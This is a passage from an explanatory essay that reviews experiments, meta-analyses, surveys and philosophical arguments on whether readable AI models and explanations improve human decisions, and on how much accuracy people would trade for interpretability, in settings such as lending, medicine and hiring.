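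The explanations of reviews came from a separate method applied to a neural network, so those results do not show what happens when people can read the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear formula. The formula used either two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants saw its weights, while others saw it as a black box. For ordinary apartments, its rounded predictions were the same in every condition, so the conditions differed only in how the formula was presented.

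The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who could read the two-feature formula scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher on simulatability, the ability to predict the model's output. But their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have done better by following the model more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

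Participants also saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could read the formula corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. The table gives the size of this disadvantage for the same apartment in all four experiments, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants with a model | What they did or saw before their final estimate | Disadvantage of seeing the formula (standard deviations) |
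|---|---|---|---|
| 1, New York prices | 998 | Guessed the model's prediction | 0.2 |
| 2, typical US prices | 598 | Guessed the model's prediction | 0.3 |
| 3 | 802 | Gave their own estimate before seeing the model | 0.0 |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Saw the model's prediction | 0.4 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | Read that the apartment was unusual | 0.0 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for this disadvantage. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people who could read the formula guessed its prediction well, so they started from a figure that was far too high. But the disadvantage remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing. This points to the second explanation, information overload, in which people who are busy with the weights pay less attention to the apartment.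 A warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the worst estimates for ordinary apartments.

More information can help people rather than overwhelm them. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) gave machine-learning experts a model that predicted kidney injury, first with one explanation and then with several complementary ones. The experts' performance and confidence both improved. Their training may have helped them handle the extra information, although they had also had longer to think about each case by the time they saw the later explanations.

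The apartment experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a readable model helps people catch its errors, and they suggest that it can make people worse at catching them. But the disadvantage was small to moderate, and it concerned extreme cases that the researchers had partly made up, judged by participants who were not estate agents. The researchers knew that extra bathrooms would distort the formula's predictions because they had read the formula themselves. A readable model may therefore help a developer look for errors in advance, even if it does not help a user price the next apartment.

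### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can show whether such findings are typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

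People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). This shortfall did not differ significantly between cases where the AI gave explanations (−0.25) and cases where it didn't (−0.21).

Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (0.46), and when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the AI again 73%, but together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation would do little to help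 a loan officer who is a poor judge of applicants.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of what explanations add. This meta-analysis of 27 articles, with 7,706 participants, compared people who received an AI's answer and an explanation with people who received only AI support. On average, explanations improved task performance slightly. The gain was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true gain may be even smaller. No type of explanation was significantly better than the others.

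The newest meta-analysis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers up to 26 October 2026. As in 2024, teams did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). This time, teams gained more over people alone when the AI gave explanations. But the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, and a larger gain over people alone does not mean that the team beat the AI. The analysis left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it does not apply directly to tools like the bank's ten-line score.

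Explanations may work better when people can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. With both explanations and this feedback, the team tended to beat the better partner working alone (effect size 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect. With explanations but no feedback, the team did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31).

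None of these studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. In the experiment on beer reviews, teams received feedback after every answer and were more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but they did equally well without explanations. Feedback on new loans comes slowly, but the bank could let its officers practise on old applications whose outcomes it knows.

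### Doctors and nurses

Many professionals rely too much on the system and accept answers they would have rejected if they had judged the case alone, even though they know more about their tasks than online workers do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

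People may follow a system even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. According to the paper, they may have done so because the recommendations looked plausible, saved effort or were hard to check independently.

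Dermatologists relied on AI much less. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues asked 223 of them to classify 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. It rose by about 3 points when the advice was right and fell by about 7 when it was wrong. At those rates, advice that was right less than 70% of the time would have lowered their overall accuracy.

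AI help can also produce large gains. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one. A meta-analysis of 23 cancer studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without. They correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer when they used AI and 82% when they didn't. The overall difference in accuracy was not significant, however. These studies compare AI help with no help, so they do not show whether explanations or readable models contributed.

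Some of the evidence in favour of explanations has the same problem. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses with explainable AI and four found no change. One of the 23 found a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, but its doctors received AI assistance and explanations together, and the assistance alone might have had the same effect.

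Some studies suggest that explanations help people catch errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites an experiment that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's answer moved them towards the correct answer. The explanation may have made them reconsider their own reasoning as well as the AI's.

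### Asking for the person's judgement first

If people stop examining a case once they see the model's answer, a bank could ask its officers to record their own decision first. Researchers call designs that make people think for themselves cognitive forcing, and papers cited in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) report that it can reduce over-reliance. The apartment experiments are consistent with this, since people who had already estimated every price corrected the model's mistake equally well whether or not they could read its formula.

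Judging before seeing the model's advice takes time. Some participants in the experiment on reviews used the highlighted words to read faster, and they would lose that benefit if they had to form an opinion before seeing them. Bansal and colleagues describe a "strong tension" between speed, accuracy and independence. People who have committed to an answer may also ignore good advice, which raises *w*. The dermatologists gave their own answers first and then gained little from the AI, although that study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

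The bank could also divide the work, so that nobody has to judge the model's answer. In a study that the 2024 meta-analysis describes, an AI classified the images on which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, too, teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, though again the comparison was between different studies.

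A person and a model can also judge each case separately, with a fixed rule to combine their judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements this way makes decisions more accurate than giving people AI advice. As an invented example, suppose a bank's model judges 90% of applicants correctly, each of its officers judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The bank follows the model and the first officer when they agree, and a second officer decides when they don't.

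The model and the first officer agree on the right answer for 72% of applicants and disagree on 26%. The second officer decides four fifths of the disagreements correctly, which adds 20.8 percentage points, for an overall accuracy of 92.8%. This is more accurate than the model alone, even if nobody can interpret the model. The bank has to pay one officer to judge every application and another to judge about a quarter of them. The gain in accuracy is smaller if the officers and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

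## How much accuracy people say they would give up, and the ethical arguments

Suppose the bank has searched hard for a more accurate readable model, but its score is still right for only 87% of applicants, compared with 88% for the ensemble. Among 10,000 applicants, the score makes 100 more mistakes. In some of these cases the bank rejects people who would have repaid, and in others it loses money by lending to people who default. In return, every applicant can find out how her score was calculated. Researchers have asked the public, patients and doctors whether they would accept this kind of exchange, and philosophers have argued about whether people should.

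### What people choose when the two conflict

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one study, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was for each system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. In another, average ratings from 261 Americans were above 3.7 whether the system was right 60% or 90% of the time.

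The researchers then asked a representative sample of 1,344 Americans to trade off the two qualities by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. The average answer modestly favoured accuracy. It was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, based on the published test statistics, so individual answers varied widely.

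When explainability did not reduce accuracy, people rated it as more important if the stakes were high or if the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines. When they had to choose between the two, they favoured accuracy more under these same conditions, though in the representative sample this shift was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In HIVE, the study of image explanations, by contrast, people demanded a larger gain in accuracy before they would give up explanations when the stakes were higher.

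The way the questions were asked may explain part of this difference. HIVE's participants gave a figure in percentage points, while the slider had no numbers and ended at an AI that was "not at all accurate", which nobody would want to use. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive. Their results show whether people favour accuracy or interpretability, but not how many percentage points of accuracy they would give up.

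### Two citizens' juries

Survey respondents may never have thought about the question before. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries that had five days to consider it. The organisers selected 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry to resemble the population of England. The jurors heard expert witnesses, debated in groups and voted on which of three systems to use in each of four situations.

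| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts (%) | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts (%) | No explanation, more accurate than experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 14 | 86 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 3 | 6 | 92 |
| Recruitment | 19 | 56 | 25 |
| Criminal justice | 42 | 36 | 22 |

Jurors thought that a stroke patient needed a correct diagnosis more than an explanation of it. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment, accuracy mattered less to them because they doubted that a job had a single best candidate, and they thought feedback could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried that the data were biased or subjective. The jurors therefore valued explanations most where people could act on them, or where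 the jurors did not trust the records that defined a correct answer.

The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. Those for the medical situations included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. Those for the other two were recruitment staff and criminal-justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. The two juries disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. No juror could vote for a fully explained system that was as accurate as the unexplained one, because the organisers had built the trade-off into the choices.

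### Surveys that vary several features at once

In a conjoint survey, people choose between invented systems whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choices. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (September 2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight such choices between systems for screening applications. People were 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it gave a "meaningful explanation", 28.5 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%, and 27.2 points more likely if a human made the final decision.

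If every percentage point of error mattered equally, providing an explanation had about the same effect as reducing wrongful rejections by nine percentage points. Wang and colleagues caution that such comparisons do not show how much of one feature people would actually give up for another. The survey also offered explanations without asking people to give up anything for them, and it did not specify their quality. The description could apply equally to a readable model or a black box with a post-hoc explanation.

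In health care, the results seem to conflict. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 experiments of this type. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 medical uses studied. Explainability ranked first in a survey of South African university students and last in a survey of Chinese patients.

Part of the disagreement may come from the way researchers calculate a feature's importance:

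relative importance = (value of the feature's best level − value of its worst level) / sum of these differences for all features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people value each percentage point of accuracy at 0.1 and an explanation at 1, so they would always give up ten points for an explanation. If a survey offers systems with 90% to 95% accuracy, the difference between the least and most accurate systems is worth 0.5, and the relative importance of explanation is 1/1.5, or 67%. If it offers systems with 60% to 100% accuracy, that difference is worth 4, and the relative importance of explanation falls to 1/5, or 20%. Explanation would rank above accuracy in the first survey and below it in the second, even though people's preferences are the same in both.

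In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults about an AI that diagnoses rashes. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI performed better than a specialist than when it performed worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points, and approval by the US drug regulator added 11.1. The survey did not include explainability.

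Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 596 people in Singapore for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Explainability had a relative importance of 27.7%, and the quality of the AI's suggestions only about 9%. But the worst quality on offer was "as good as a doctor's", so nobody had to accept a worse diagnosis than a doctor's to get an explanation. The result therefore hardly conflicts with the juries' votes.

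Patients in other surveys also favoured explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability had a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Toh and colleagues report that about 70% of the hospital patients surveyed in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) preferred explainable AI even if it was less accurate. People who accept a small loss of accuracy may still refuse a larger one, as many participants in the companion rule-list study did.

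How a survey describes the black box can also affect the answers. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 86.6% of participants could imagine preferring an AI that reasons like "a thoughtful, informed person" if all the systems were equally accurate. One of the alternatives was called "Process-Hidden AI", a name that suggests concealment. Most participants still considered accuracy essential.

### Doctors' preferences and their behaviour

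Doctors often say they want explanations when they don't have to give up accuracy for them. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked to trade any accuracy for it. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports interviews with clinicians about software that reads heart traces. Most did not necessarily want to know how it reached its decisions if high accuracy was guaranteed. Some said they had no time for explanations in an emergency. The 14 clinical experts interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) valued explanations particularly in complex or unfamiliar cases.

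Stated preferences may not predict what doctors do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), AI recommendations changed the doses doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made little further difference. Doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced them.

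None of the health-care experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed compared people's stated choices with real ones. People may also use a system without approving of it. In Wang and colleagues' survey of job seekers, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it.

### Hinton's surgeon and London's case for accuracy

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for accuracy in a 2020 Twitter post. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. If 100 patients had to use the human surgeon instead, about ten fewer would be cured.

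The philosopher Alex London makes a fuller case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that, in medicine, explaining how a result came about can matter less than producing it and checking that it is correct. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, for example, before anyone knew how it relieved pain. A convincing account of why a treatment should work can also turn out to be wrong, while careful testing can show that a treatment is reliable even if nobody understands the mechanism. According to Fazelpour's *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), London also argues that hospitals can pursue some aims of interpretability, including safety, by other means, such as checking a model's accuracy on diverse data.

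Hinton's example assumes the trade-off it is meant to illustrate. It compares an AI surgeon with a human surgeon, whose brain people can't interpret either. Measuring the accuracy lost to interpretability requires the cure rate of the best AI surgeon whose workings people can follow, which the example omits. If that AI also cures 90% of patients, no accuracy is lost, and if it cures 84%, the loss is six percentage points. A large loss is plausible for a machine that has to interpret images during an operation, but much less so for predicting arrests from tabular data, where a list of three rules did as well as COMPAS.

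London's comparison with drugs supports stricter testing than most models undergo. Drug makers usually have to run trials in which some patients receive the drug and others do not, while model developers often measure accuracy on old records. The pneumonia model's dangerous asthma pattern, for example, looked accurate on such records. Records from more hospitals would not have revealed the problem if those hospitals also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Reading the model did reveal it, and a trial might have done so too.

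A drug also stays the same after its approval, while developers keep updating models. Fazelpour points out that an update can raise overall accuracy while making a model worse on the cases in which its users had learned to trust it. Nussberger and colleagues write that a drug whose mechanism is unknown may have dangerous effects in combination with other drugs. They expect similar risks when several AI systems interact, for example when one diagnoses patients and another decides who gets scarce treatment.

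When a readable model is moved to a new hospital, people who know the hospital have a chance to notice why the model might fail there, though the experiments with users showed that people often miss such problems. Readability does not itself make the model accurate there. London's argument supports choosing a black box that has done well in a trial on similar patients over a readable model that nobody has tested.

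### Reasons that people can contest

A patient and her doctor both want the correct diagnosis, but a loan applicant and a bank may want different things. If the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because of two missed payments, she can check the record and dispute it if it is wrong. If the bank tells her only that its model is right 88% of the time, she has nothing to dispute. The EU's data-protection law gives people a qualified right to contest some fully automated decisions, but that right is hard to exercise without knowing the grounds for the decision.

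On this view, an institution owes reasons to the people it judges, even if explaining its decisions does not make them more accurate. Fazelpour quotes Babic and colleagues, who would put accuracy first in diagnosis but might sacrifice some when a system allocates resources, as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". The juries did not make this distinction. Although donated kidneys are a scarce resource, 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system for matching them. But a majority vote does not settle what an institution owes someone it has wrongly refused.

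The job seekers' choices offer some support for valuing procedures for their own sake. If people wanted the right to appeal only to correct mistakes, they should value it more when a system makes more mistakes. But Wang and colleagues found that an appeal to a human reviewer made a system about 15.6 percentage points more attractive on average, and that this effect changed by less than three points as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. They caution that applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a worse system.

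Appeals could also make up for lost accuracy. Among 10,000 applicants, the bank's ensemble makes 1,200 mistakes and its score makes 1,300. If the score's reasons helped applicants overturn 100 more wrongful refusals than they could under the ensemble, without helping people who would default, both models would leave the same number of mistakes after appeals. The survey of job seekers doesn't show whether this is realistic, because it did not specify how well appeals worked.

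The bank could also give reasons without a readable model by attaching a post-hoc explanation to the ensemble's decision, but the applicant might then dispute a factor that had little influence on that decision. Alternatively, an officer could review each appeal from the beginning, which would give the applicant a new decision but not the reasons for the original one.

### Whether the conflict is real

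Some philosophers argue that the question is badly posed. Fazelpour criticises the assumption that a conflict between two properties of a model is automatically a conflict between the values behind them. One reason is that a measure may miss what people care about. A US health-care model used spending as a measure of medical need, but spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A black box that predicted spending more accurately could therefore have been worse at finding the people who most needed care. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. In one study, people lost trust in a prediction when they learned that it came from a simple decision tree.

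Most models also have human users, who change over time. A less accurate model can lead to better decisions if doctors understand when to overrule it, or if they learn from it and improve the data. Fazelpour argues that London overlooks this possibility, even though medical AI usually advises doctors instead of replacing them.

That reply depends on whether the gains occur. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could read the formula were no better, and sometimes worse, at correcting its worst mistake. Fazelpour shows that giving up some of a model's accuracy can improve the final decisions, but not that it usually does. A bank that measures joint accuracy may also find that the ensemble still performs better. The conflict then lies in the whole system of officers, records and appeals rather than in the model. Fazelpour accepts that a wider view reveals new conflicts, for example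 because giving more people a say can cause delays.

Grote and Buchholz argue in the draft paper *Shaking up the dogma* that choosing between accuracy and interpretability need not involve moral values. They say a trade-off exists only if nobody can achieve both aims at once and the choice is hard because each option is better in some respect. They know of no general proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in this way, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict with each other.

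They describe two ways to resolve the trade-off. Sometimes good data and meaningful features let researchers achieve both accuracy and interpretability, as with the short rule list for predicting arrests. In other cases, one aim clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, a black box that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists do not yet understand how proteins fold, but they can test its predictions in the laboratory, so it makes sense to choose the most accurate model for now.

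The AlphaFold argument works because the scientists who use AlphaFold largely agree on the goal and can check the results. It is harder to apply to lending, where the moral question becomes who sets the goal. A bank could declare that only predicting defaults matters, which would make the choice between accuracy and interpretability easy, but applicants who want reasons have not agreed to that goal.

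For medical images, Grote and Buchholz point to IAIA-BL, the mammogram classifier that compares parts of images. They acknowledge that calling it interpretable changes the meaning of the word, since the network is not simple and qualifies because it has medical knowledge built in. The disagreement then becomes about what counts as interpretable. Grote and Buchholz also accept that some cases may not be settled without appealing to moral values.

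Even after the bank corrects its records, tests both systems with its own officers and looks for a better readable model, the ensemble may still lead to 100 fewer mistakes. Someone then has to decide whether giving reasons to all 10,000 applicants justifies 100 more mistakes. The applicants who are wrongly refused as a result may not be the ones who benefit from the reasons. In the United States, lenders are not entirely free to make this choice, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan.
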